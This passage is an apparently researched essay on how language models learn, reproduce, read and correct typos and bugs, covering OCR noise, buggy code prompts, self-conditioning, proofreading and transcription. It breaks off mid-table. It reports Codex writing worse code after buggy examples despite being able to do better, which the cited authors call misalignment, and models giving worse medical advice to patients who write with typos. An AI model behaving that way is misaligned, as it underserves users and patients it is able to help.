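Scanning errors should be easiest to find in models trained mainly on scanned text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, patents and court decisions, all of which had to be transcribed from paper.

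Some of the transcriptions are very bad. In a sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "everything" has become "everytliinff", with "li" in place of "h" and "ff" in place of "g". Other words contain stray symbols or are missing.

The researchers measured the effect of scanning errors by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. For the same amount of computation, text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the learning efficiency of text transcribed by people, averaged over 63 tests. Cleaning the scanned text with simple search-and-replace patterns raised this to about 70%.

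This effect is much larger than the one Ru and colleagues found when they added random tokens to web text. The studies used different measures, but the errors were also in different places, since a bad scan damages the sentences that the model is supposed to learn from. The result is weak evidence about ordinary web pages, which have far fewer errors.

Newer scanning systems that use language models are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes inserted modern facts into the old texts. A corrector risks doing this when it relies too heavily on what is probable and too little on what is on the page. A fluent sentence that was never in the original is much harder to spot than a garbled word like "everytliinff", and a model trained on that sentence will learn it like any other.

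The announcement doesn't say whether talkie produces scanning errors. One published answer from the post-trained version, about Franklin Roosevelt, has none, but that is little evidence about the base model, because post-training included reward based on Claude's ratings and examples from conversations with Claude, which would favour clean spelling. Kocur's Polish models give some reason to expect scanning errors from the base model, because they followed the proportions of old and new spellings in their mostly scanned training text. But the old and new spellings were both normal words, while a scanning error such as "everytliinff" may not occur anywhere else.

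A fairly simple, direct test would be to count the errors in the output of talkie and its twin, a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues also trained, but on modern web text. Suppose talkie's training text has the same share of corrupted words as Kocur's, 1.57%, and the twin's has the same misspelling rate as the .com and .org pages. If both models matched their training text at temperature 1, then in 10,000 words of output each, talkie would produce about 157 corrupted words and the twin about 4 misspellings. The errors would probably cluster in a few badly garbled passages, so the test should use many short samples rather than one long one.

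Anyone could download both base models from the talkie page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and do this count. But as of May 2026, the developers had not released the training text. Without it, an outsider who found few scanning errors in talkie's output couldn't tell whether the model produces them less often than they appear in that text or whether the developers had removed most of them before training.

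## Tests of what models write after an error

A model that has learned that errors cluster should write more errors after one appears in the text. Most tests of this use computer code, which researchers can run to see whether it works. A mistake in a program, or bug, can be as small as one wrong letter.

### Buggy examples in the prompt

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on Python code from GitHub. The team wrote 164 short programming problems with automatic tests, and the largest Codex model solved 28.8% of them in a single attempt.

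To see how Codex reacted to errors, researchers wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex three solved problems, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy, followed by a new problem to solve. One of the buggy programs was supposed to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but it used "s", the variable for the whole sentence, where it needed "i", the variable for a single word. The program ran, but its output was wrong.

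Codex wrote worse programs after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the models to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The examples were finished programs unrelated to the new problem, so their bugs couldn't break the new program directly.

Chen and colleagues argue that Codex was imitating the errors, rather than getting confused because the buggy code was so unusual. They point out that GitHub contains plenty of poor code and that they chose bugs they expected to be common there, such as off-by-one errors (counting one too many or one too few) and single-character typos. They call the result a misalignment because Codex didn't write the code the user wanted, even though its better results after correct examples show that it could.

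This is a good argument, though Chen and colleagues did not measure how common their bugs were in the training data. Three buggy programs in a row may also be rarer than any one of the bugs.

The effect appeared at a temperature of 0.2, which should remove nearly all scattered typos. Errors in code can still appear at this setting because a programming problem often involves a close decision. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 55% to the right step and 45% to a wrong one. At a temperature of 0.2, it picks the right step 73% of the time. If buggy examples reverse the two probabilities, it picks the right step only 27% of the time. By comparison, if typos in the context raise the probability of misspelling the next word to 4%, all of it on one spelling, the misspelling appears about once in eight million tries at the same temperature. Bad examples can therefore do much more damage to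 a program than to the spelling of common words.

### Bugs in unfinished code

Programmers often ask a model to continue code that already contains a mistake. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*. They changed one operator in a correct program to its opposite, such as a plus to a minus, cut the program off somewhere after the change, and had models finish it. They built a second test from real mistakes in programs submitted to coding contests.

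The table shows how often CodeGen-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, produced a working program.

| Code the model received | Changed operator | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct beginning | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| No beginning, only the task | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Beginning with a bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |

Models did worse when given a half-written program with one wrong operator than when given no partial program. Dinh and colleagues inspected the failures and found that in 90% of them the bug did not change the model's usual completions. In other cases the model changed its completion but still failed to work around the bug.

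One of their examples is a program that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The altered version subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. The natural next line checks whether the balance is less than zero, which is right in the original program but wrong here. The program could still work by checking whether the balance is greater than zero, since every amount now has the wrong sign.

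A model that writes the natural line continues as if the programmer had typed a plus instead of a minus. That would suit the reader of a letter, but the program fails because the computer follows the minus sign as written. Dinh and colleagues also guaranteed this failure by keeping only changes that made the original program fail. Training text probably contains few programs that compensate for a wrong sign in later lines, because programmers who notice the error usually go back and fix it.

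These results don't refute Chen and colleagues' explanation, because ignoring a bug in a finished, unrelated program wouldn't have made Codex's own code worse. But they show that worse code after a bug isn't necessarily imitation. They also show that models can miss a single wrong operator, so it's less certain that Codex recognized each subtle bug as a sign of careless programming, though three buggy programs in a row give a model more evidence of carelessness than one changed symbol.

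The gap in success rate between correct and buggy beginnings widened from 42 percentage points in the smaller CodeGen model to 52 in the larger one, mainly because the larger model succeeded more often after correct beginnings. After a bug, the larger model kept 5.6% of its success rate, compared with 1.6% for the smaller one. These results also weaken one possible argument for imitation based on the Codex test. The argument is that a confused model should become less confused as it grows, but the gap in that test widened.

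Dinh and colleagues then tried to repair the code. One method found the line containing the token whose probability was furthest below that of the model's most likely token, used a second model to rewrite that line, and then completed the program. On the changed operators, this raised CodeGen-2B's success rate from 3.1% to 24.9%. When the beginning was already correct, the same method lowered the rate from 54.9% to 49.6%, because it sometimes rewrote good code. Spelling correctors face the same trade-off. On the real mistakes, rewriting reached only 7.2%, slightly below the rate from deleting the faulty beginning and starting again.

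### Old bugs in new completions

A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in its prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects and their fixes. They gave seven models the code before each buggy line and compared the next line each model wrote with both the bug and the fix. As a control, the models also completed lines of similar structure that had no known bug.

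GPT-4's output exactly matched the fixed line in 12.27% of the bug-prone cases and the right line in 29.85% of the normal ones. The researchers did not run the code, so a correct line written differently would not count. Lines that programmers once got wrong may also be harder to write. The lower figure alone therefore doesn't show that old bugs in the training text caused GPT-4's mistakes.

The seven models together wrote 495 lines identical to the fix and 415 identical to the historical bug. Guo and colleagues report that on average 44.44% of the models' buggy lines were identical to the historical bug, and the rest only resembled it. The counts in their table give a somewhat lower figure, about 40% of all the buggy lines, or 37% if each model counts equally. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

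In most cases, the models can't have copied these bugs from the context, because about 77% of the fixes in Defects4J change a single line and the models saw only the code before it. The models may have memorized the buggy versions, which were public for some time. Another possibility is that the surrounding code makes the same mistake likely for both programmers and models. In one case, a programmer needed to read the outline of a second shape, "p2", but typed "p1". GPT-3.5 made the same one-character mistake, which is easy to make when the code needs two nearly identical lines.

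Guo and colleagues tested two of the models on newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training text. The results for GPT-4o help distinguish between the two explanations.

| Line written by GPT-4o | Defects4J | Newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the bug | 27.8% | 6.2% |
| Identical to the fix | 27.7% | 11.2% |
| Closer to the bug | 5.9% | 23.7% |
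| Closer to the fix | 4.8% | 17.4% |

GPT-4o copied the newer bugs exactly far less often than those from Defects4J, while Gemma-7B did so slightly more often (5.9% versus 3.3%). The newer bugs were therefore not simply harder to reproduce word for word, so memorization best explains most of GPT-4o's exact copies from Defects4J. Even on the newer code, GPT-4o's lines resembled the bug about as often as the fix. This is partly because the buggy and fixed versions of a line are usually similar, and the scoring counts a line that resembles both as only one of them. But the 6.2% of lines that matched a newer bug exactly suggest that a model can also make the programmer's mistake without having memorized it.

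Choosing among several completions didn't help much. Guo and colleagues generated lines with all seven models and kept the one most similar to the others. Of the chosen lines that resembled either the bug or the fix, an average of 51% were closer to the fix. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did no better than the other models. It reproduced the fix exactly in 13.9% of cases and the bug in 11.9%.

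Programmers are known to have got every one of these lines wrong, so the roughly equal numbers of bugs and fixes don't measure how often models write bugs in ordinary code. The results do show that a model can repeat an old error after a prompt that contains no errors, so cleaning up the prompt won't always prevent this.

### Misspelled answers to correctly spelled text

The evidence closest to spelling comes from *Broken Tokens?*, which tested models on correctly spelled instructions split into single characters. When asked for a recipe this way, a base model replied "I aam glade tio hear" and later wrote of "gauests" at "your hoome". In replies from the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, at most 32% of the words were on a list of the 10,000 most common English words.

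The researchers suggest that the models understood the words but took the unusual tokens for misspellings, and that base models then continued in the same style. This makes sense, because a tokenizer normally splits a common word such as "guests" only when it is misspelled.

Two tests of Llama 3.1 support parts of this explanation. In the first, the researchers split a word into unusual tokens and asked the models to repeat it, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the post-trained model 92.0%, so the base model could recover the right word even though it wrote nonsense in longer replies. In the second, the researchers showed the models a misspelled word in its usual tokens and the correct word in unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the post-trained model 55.8%. Scores this close to 50% fit the idea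 that unusual tokens look like typos to a model, but a model that couldn't do the task at all would also score about 50%.

To find out why post-training on example conversations removed most of the bad spelling, the researchers repeated this training on a small Llama model in several ways and measured the share of common words in its replies.

| Training | Share of common words |
|---|---|
| Instructions and answers, with markers between them | 79% |
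| Instructions and answers, without markers | 7% |
| Ordinary passages cut in two, with markers between the parts | 18% |

The model learned to write clean replies only when its training separated the user's text from the answer and the answer actually responded to an instruction. After this training, a model no longer has to continue in the style of the text before it. Simple question and answer labels also worked, as long as the model had trained with them. Base models that had such labels in their prompts but lacked this training still wrote nonsense.

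Unusual tokenization is not a typo, because every letter is correct. No one could produce it by typing, since the tokenizer would put the usual tokens back together. The models had also never seen an instruction split into characters in training, so Chen and colleagues' argument against confusion doesn't apply here. Confusion may explain some of the nonsense, especially the repeated phrases.

*Broken Tokens?* shows that base models can produce misspellings after text they treat as misspelled. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar result with real errors in an artificial grammar. Neither experiment tested text with only a few typos.

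### A model's own mistakes

In a long task, the errors in the context may be the model's own. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simple task. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one of the words and had to add its number to a running total.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. To test whether this happened only because the text was getting longer, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy in turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. This meant that a mistake in turn 50 could not make turn 100 wrong just by carrying over.

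The more errors the earlier answers contained, the less accurate the models became, an effect Sinha and colleagues call "self-conditioning". Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect after 100 turns if the earlier answers were all correct, so length alone was no longer a problem. But they too became less accurate when the earlier answers contained errors.

We would expect a good predictor to continue a pattern of wrong answers in its prompt. The researchers connect this effect to the way models learn from examples in a prompt. The same ability that lets a model pick up a task from a few correct answers may also lead it to answer wrongly after seeing wrong ones.

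They looked for the same pattern in more realistic work by reading records of failed attempts by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, resembled self-conditioning, compared with 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% in simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates. An agent that keeps repeating a bad search may have no better search to try, and it is hard to tell whether earlier failures caused later ones without changing the agent's history.

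Asking the models to check their previous answers helped some Gemma models at first, but the checks made the text so long that the models ran out of context sooner. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better. That is easy in this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, but many other tasks depend on earlier details.

### Reasoning models and wrong drafts

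Earlier errors did not seem to affect reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate in turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to continue in the same style. The models also started each turn without their earlier reasoning and did not refer back to their previous answers.

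A harder test gave less encouraging results. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. They tested 11 models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, using problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The next table shows the average results across four sets of competition mathematics problems.

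| Model | Correct with no draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The drops for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 are small enough that chance could explain much of them, since each set had only 10 to 21 problems. The drops for the open models are much larger, and similar drops appeared in the other subjects.

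Qwen3 models appear in both experiments, so reasoning alone can't explain why errors affected them in only one. In the running-total task, a model could ignore its old answers and still do the next sum. Here it had to study a failed attempt at the problem it was trying to solve. A wrong solution may also mislead a model with a persuasive false step, which is different from the model inferring that the writer is careless.

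Cheng and colleagues tested how drafts influenced the models' answers using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each answer has a definite structure, so the researchers could count the changes needed to turn one into another. Answers written after a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than answers written without one, even when the researchers told the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned them against copying it.

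Models did not always recover from an error they had recognized. In cases where a model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the Nemotron models recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft. GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, whereas taking a majority vote among separate attempts steadily improved its results. Most of the other tests used drafts from different models, so the revision test is the study's clearest case of a reasoning model's own errors making its later answers worse.

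Cheng and colleagues tried to train GPT-OSS-20B to reject wrong drafts, using 80,000 examples. In half of them, the model rejected a wrong draft and restarted the problem from scratch, and in the other half it accepted a correct draft. On one set of problems, accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 18% to 41%, still below the 52% it reached with no draft. On another set, it rose by only two percentage points. The training also made the model less able to use correct drafts, much as a cautious typo corrector leaves more typos in place.

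Removing bad material from the drafts worked better for some models. The model first planned its own approach without seeing the draft, then used that plan to decide which parts of the draft to keep. On one set of mathematics problems, Nemotron-32B solved 92% with the filtered draft, 80% with no draft, and 65% with the unfiltered draft. GPT-OSS-20B did better with the filtered draft than with the unfiltered one, but did best with no draft.

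### Long outputs and faulty input

An error in a long output doesn't always mean that more will follow. In the earlier example of careful and careless writers, a model that predicts the writers perfectly and is sampled at temperature 1 will write four texts in five with about 2 typos per 1,000 words and one in five with about 40. The average is 9.6, the same as for the writers. Learning that errors cluster changes how they are distributed among the texts, but not how many there are in total.

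The total rises if the model also makes mistakes of its own, as it did in the running-total task. If the same model accidentally garbles the first word of a text, it will predict the rest as if a careless writer had probably written it, and the expected number of typos in the next 1,000 words rises from about 10 to about 34. The same accident after 100 correct words raises the expected number in the next 900 from about 2 to about 5. Errors near the beginning of a long text therefore matter most, and fixing them and regenerating what follows is better than correcting the finished text. At a low temperature the effect on spelling should be very small, but it can remain serious for calculations and code, where the right answer is often more probable than the alternatives by a smaller margin.

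Autocomplete and base models continue the user's own text, so errors in it are more likely to affect the style of what comes next than errors in a chat message are. In a chat, markers separate the user's message from the reply, and post-training has taught the model to write well whatever the message looks like. None of these experiments counted the misspellings in a chatbot's replies to ordinary messages with a few typos, but the results of *Broken Tokens?* suggest there would be few.

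Mistakes in the content are more dangerous, because post-training doesn't stop a model from relying on what the user supplies. Programmers are better off fixing a known bug before asking for the next lines, since the model may write code that would work only if the bug were gone. After a wrong answer, starting a new conversation without the failed attempt often works better than explaining what was wrong with it. If part of the attempt is useful, the user can copy only that part.

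## Tests of reading, repairing and copying misspelled text

Users want a chatbot to understand the intended words in a misspelled question, correct misspellings when proofreading, and keep them when quoting exactly. Being good at guessing intended words helps a model answer questions and proofread, but it can make the model worse at copying text exactly.

### Typos in questions

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues wrote a program that imitates typing mistakes on the keyboards of 12 languages. It replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adds or drops a letter, or swaps two letters typed with different hands. It leaves numbers alone, so a typo can't change the figures in a problem. The researchers used it to misspell test questions for 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families,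 at rates of one, four and seven typos per ten words. Even the lowest rate is about 15 times the rate of spelling errors that Flachs and colleagues found in Yahoo Answers posts.

With one typo per ten words, the post-trained models' average scores fell by 4% to 10%. Larger Gemma and OLMo models lost less than smaller ones, but the Qwen models showed no such trend. Losses were small in English. Qwen's average fell from 62.3 to 58.8 and OLMo's from 57.5 to 55.8, while Gemma's rose slightly. In Hindi, all three families lost about 9% or 10%.

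The effect also depended on the task. The Qwen models could judge whether one sentence follows from another almost as well with one typo per ten words as with none. They had more trouble with school mathematics problems, where one misread word can change the whole calculation. Their score on these problems fell from around 40 on clean text to around 27 at the highest typo rate.

Post-training raised the scores but did not make the models less sensitive to typos. Typos often lowered the post-trained models' scores at least as much as those of their base versions, though this may be partly because higher scores can fall further. The result fits the idea that models learn to understand misspelled text mainly by predicting text that contains typos.

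If language models learn from the typos in their training text, they should cope best with the typos people really make. Zhao and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B. At one typo per ten words, it solved 53.8% of the mathematics problems when the typos were based on the keyboard layout and 53.3% when they came from Wikipedia's edit history, but only 46.9% when they were generated without regard to the layout. The researchers suggest that the model had seen similar typos in training. The results support this only weakly, because on a reading test the Wikipedia misspellings did slightly more harm than the typos generated without regard to the layout.

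Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) collected the Wikipedia misspellings for *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* from edits that changed a single letter of a word. They tested nine older models in six languages, misspelling roughly one word in eight. Average performance fell by 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points. The models lost about 5 points when judging whether one sentence follows from another, but less than 1 point when sorting requests into seven types. Some of the drop probably came from one-letter edits that turned one real word into another and changed the meaning of the sentence.

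A third task was to find names in a text. The researchers simulated typos for this task because their collection contained few misspelled names. They also fine-tuned one model, BLOOM-7B, on text with typos. In English, its score on misspelled text rose only from 39.6 to 40.1, while its score on clean text fell from 45.7 to 43.5. The gap between the two scores therefore narrowed mainly because the model got worse on clean text. Scores on misspelled text rose more in Spanish (2.7 points) and French (1.6 points). These gains are much smaller than those in Allen-Zhu and Li's artificial grammar, perhaps because BLOOM had already seen many typos in its original training.

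The scoring method can reverse the apparent effect of typos. In a 2026 test of Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the testers added typos at rates of up to 16%. At that rate, "The quick brown fox jumps" became "Thhe qucuk brown fox jjmuups". Accuracy fell by 9% for Opus, the larger model, but rose by 22% for Haiku, a smaller one.

Haiku often wrote several blocks of code in one answer, and the scoring program read only the last. As the typos increased, Haiku more often wrote a single block, so the program missed less of its work and its score rose. When the testers scored every block, the improvement disappeared. Haiku got worse with typos on two other tests, one of reasoning and one of science. At a typo rate of about 3%, which the testers considered normal for people, the models mostly kept their accuracy.

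A model can also correct a question before it answers. *Active typo correction outperforms passive typo correction in GPT-3.5* tested this on multiple-choice questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly in their original form. With a key word in each question misspelled, the model got 88.8% right, and 92.0% if it first rewrote the question. But in rewriting, it sometimes changed a badly garbled word to the wrong one, and then answered a different question. A model that answers the misspelled question directly can still use the rest of the sentence to make up for a word it doesn't recognize.

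### Typos in patients' messages

A model might read every word of a message correctly and still give different advice because of how it is written. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues studied this in medicine in *The Medium is the Message* (2025). According to Medical Economics, they made nine kinds of change to patients' messages across more than 6,700 clinical scenarios, and compared the treatment that models recommended before and after. The changes included typos, extra spaces, informal or dramatic language, and missing or swapped gender markers.

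*Typos, Slang Trip Up AI Medical Assessments* (Thompson, 2025) reports that changes to the text, including typos and a dramatic tone, made the models more likely to tell patients to manage a problem themselves instead of seeking an appointment. Because this finding covers the changes as a group, it doesn't show that typos alone would have the same effect. A doctor may also learn something about the patient from a dramatic tone, but rarely from a typo.

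*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their recommendations more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or the style of the language changed but the medical content stayed the same.

One possible explanation is that models infer things about people from how they write. Next-token prediction rewards this, as in the earlier example of careful and careless writers. A patient who makes typos might then get the kind of answer that similar messages received in the training text. If this conjecture is right, a model could read a typo correctly and still give worse advice because of it.

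### Correcting spelling and grammar

Researchers usually judge a corrector by its precision, the share of its changes that are right, and its recall, the share of the errors that it fixes. A model that over-corrects, for example by replacing good words with synonyms, may have high recall but has low precision. A common score, F0.5, combines precision P and recall R and gives more weight to precision:

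F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R)

*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models on BEA-2019, a standard set of essays by learners of English. The essays contain grammar and punctuation errors as well as misspellings. The table shows the paper's results for Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro and, for comparison, the best single model that other researchers had trained specifically for this task. Recall is calculated from precision and F0.5 in every row except the second.

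| System | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, plain request | 53% | 74% | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, detailed instructions | 74% | 68% | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro, tuned instructions | 82% | 66% | 78.3 |
| Gemma 2 (27B), trained for correction | 82% | 67% | 78.7 |

With the plain request to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, nearly half of Gemini's changes were wrong under the test's scoring, which also counts a harmless synonym as a mistake. The detailed instructions were to make as few changes as possible. They included a list of 25 error types and eight examples, and the model received 15 sentences at a time. The researchers tuned these instructions by having Claude Opus 4.6 revise them repeatedly and keeping only the revisions that improved a cheaper Gemini model's results.

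With the tuned instructions, a general-purpose model was almost as good as the dedicated corrector. It improved because it changed less correct text, although it also fixed somewhat fewer errors than before. Better instructions can therefore reduce over-correction in these models, but a short request to "fix the spelling and grammar" is likely to produce a lot of it.

Models also left a larger share of sentences unchanged when given more of them at once. When Karpo and Chernodub increased the number from one to 120, the share that Gemini 3.1-Pro left unchanged rose from 34% to 51%. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, it rose from 44% to 81%. They suspect that each sentence then gets less of the model's attention, but they did not test this.

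Instructions that suit one model may not suit another. Qwen3-8B fixed 7% of the errors with the instructions tuned for Gemini, compared with 30% with the untuned ones. *Encode Errors* (2026) reports that larger models tend to correct too much, which raises recall and lowers precision. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) deliberately gets a model to over-correct so that it finds more errors, then corrects the model's output in a second step.

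Precision would be lower on text with fewer errors, as in Wilcox-O'Hearn's tests. Suppose a corrector has a precision of 82% and a recall of 66% on essays with 100 errors per 1,000 words. On an article with 10 errors per 1,000 words, its precision would be about 30% if its recall and the share of correct words it changed stayed the same.

### Copying a sentence with its mistake

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of the eleven winning tasks, Resisting Correction, a model has to repeat a sentence exactly, without correcting it. The sentence contains something unusual, such as a typo, a changed word in a famous quotation, or a plural in place of a singular.

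The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input and a few ordinary sentences copied exactly. It then gives a test sentence, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions.", and ends with the start of the copy, up to the word "follow". The model passes if it gives "prios" a higher probability than "priors". People who checked a sample of the 7,344 examples agreed with the expected answer every time.

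Small models usually passed, and larger ones failed more often. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models are more strongly biased toward grammatical sentences, which makes the bias harder to override with an instruction. In noisy-channel terms, the prior outweighs the input text.

The decline was steeper in two series of models that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained further using human ratings, even though that training was partly meant to make them follow instructions. The Anthropic models normally received text as a dialogue, and the test's different format may have affected their results.

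In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave the same task to PaLM, a series of base models from Google. They also tried adding one more worked example to the prompt.

| Parameters | Accuracy, standard prompt | Accuracy, one added example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 92.6% | 95.2% |
| 8 billion | 72.8% | 90.9% |
| 62 billion | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| 540 billion | 82.7% | 98.4% |

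With the standard prompt, accuracy fell and then partly recovered as models got larger, but the largest model still did worse than the smallest. Wei and colleagues speculate that medium-sized models are distracted by an easier task, here writing the most likely next word, and that larger models learn to ignore it. They assume that the smallest models can do neither task and so score near chance. That does not fit Resisting Correction, where the smallest model was right 92.6% of the time. Copying a word from the line above is easy, and a small model may have a weaker preference for the correct spelling.

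The prompt itself seems to have been part of the problem. The sentences in the standard prompt contain no mistakes, so they fit a request to correct the text as well as a request to copy it. Adding an example from the test in which the copy kept the mistake reduced the largest model's error rate from 17.3% to 1.6%, so that model could nearly always copy a mistake once an example made the task clear.

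Reasoning also helps. The two largest PaLM models scored at least 98% when their added example included written reasoning. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning hurts performance, but on this task Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 all became more accurate when they reasoned for longer.

### Transcribing a page

A model that transcribes an image of a page has to distinguish odd letters that are on the page from its own misreadings. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested this on vision-language models (VLMs), language models that accept images. They compared 15 systems on 1,455 sharp, computer-made pages in English, Chinese and Korean, with about 5% of the characters changed. In one version, they scrambled the letters inside some words, for example turning "standard" into "sdanartd".

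On the English pages, scrambling raised the word error rate of two conventional scanning programs, Tesseract and docTR, by less than 0.2 percentage points. The increase was larger for two general-purpose models: 1.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 6.9 for InternVL3.5-4B, a small open model. But the error rate of a third general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash, rose by only 0.1 points.

These totals are a poor measure of silent correction because, in the models with large increases, most of the additional errors were in words the researchers had not changed. The next table covers only the scrambled words, and its last column is the product of the other two.

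| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of these errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words silently corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3.4% | 24% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.8% | 59% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.4% | 46% | 4.8% |

Silent correction was therefore fairly rare even in the worst of these systems. Besides general-purpose models, it also occurred in olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for reading documents. Larger models did not consistently do better. Among the Qwen3.5 models, changed words affected the 2-billion-parameter model least, and the models with 4 billion to 27 billion parameters all did about equally badly.

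Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to transcribe everything exactly and not to correct any words. This reduced the effect of scrambling on Qwen3-VL-4B from 2.0 points to 1.1, but raised its error rate on unaltered pages from 0.3% to 0.7%. The other model, Qwen3.5-4B, changed in the same directions but by less.

Models treat genuine misspellings in real documents inconsistently. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) examined transcriptions of historical documents from Uruguay (CER is the character error rate). Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas", a misspelling of the Spanish word for bees, but kept "permamentes", which should be "permanentes". A historian who sees "permamentes" in the transcript might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model kept the original spelling throughout. The conventional text-recognition program docTR did not correct the spelling but made recognition errors,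 so a transcript without corrections isn't necessarily accurate.

### Where silent correction does harm

In a chat, silent correction is usually helpful. Someone who asks for a "banana bred" recipe wants a banana bread recipe and doesn't need a comment on the spelling.

Correcting typos does harm when the exact wording matters. A misspelling in an old letter may show how the writer pronounced a word, and one in an anonymous threat may help investigators identify the sender. If a model fixes a typo in a quotation, a reader who searches the source for the corrected wording won't find it.

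Names are especially vulnerable to such errors. In a hospital, a mistake like the earlier change of "Beatty" to "Beauty" could attach a test result to the wrong patient, and if the new name were also common, nothing in the text would look wrong.

For account numbers and product codes, misreading may be a bigger danger than correction. Lee and colleagues did not alter any words containing digits, but in a separate test they replaced some words with random strings of letters and had Qwen3-VL-4B read one highlighted word at a time. The model never changed a random string back to the original word, presumably because the string gave no clue to it. But it copied only 76% of the strings exactly, and was off by a letter or two in another 17%.

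Ordinary software is the safest way to copy text that is already digital, because it doesn't change the spelling. If a model has to do the copying, the prompt should include an instruction to keep mistakes and an example of a sentence copied with its mistake. Software can then compare the copy with the original character by character.

A scanned page has no digital original to compare the model's transcription with. In English, a reader should be able to find most silent corrections by running a conventional OCR program as well and checking every disagreement against the page, since Tesseract and docTR corrected none of the scrambled words. This would be much less practical in Korean, where Tesseract's word error rate was 40% even on unaltered pages.

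## What happens inside a model when it reads a typo

A model that answers a misspelled question correctly must have recovered some of the intended meaning, and researchers have looked for where in the model this happens. A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, it keeps an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. The model predicts the next token from the final state. A neuron is a single unit in a layer that becomes active when certain patterns occur and then changes the internal state. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a property of the text from the internal state. The mathematics experiments used one to detect reasoning mistakes.

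### Neurons that respond to typos

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* looked for neurons that deal with typos in ten open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models had to name the word that matched a dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, the researchers kept only definitions it answered correctly, so its accuracy on clean text was 100%. They then inserted a random letter or digit into the part of the definition that mattered most for the answer. This typo reduced accuracy to between 69% and 96%, depending on the model.

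To separate the effects of the wrong letter and the unfamiliar tokens, the researchers also split the correct word into as many pieces as the typo. If "youneg" became "you" and "neg", for example, "young" became "y" and "oung". A neuron scored highly if it was more active on the typo than on both the normal word and the split word. The researchers called the top 0.5% of neurons "typo neurons" and switched them off by setting their output to zero. For comparison, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

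| Model and text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, clean | 100% | 98% | 84% |
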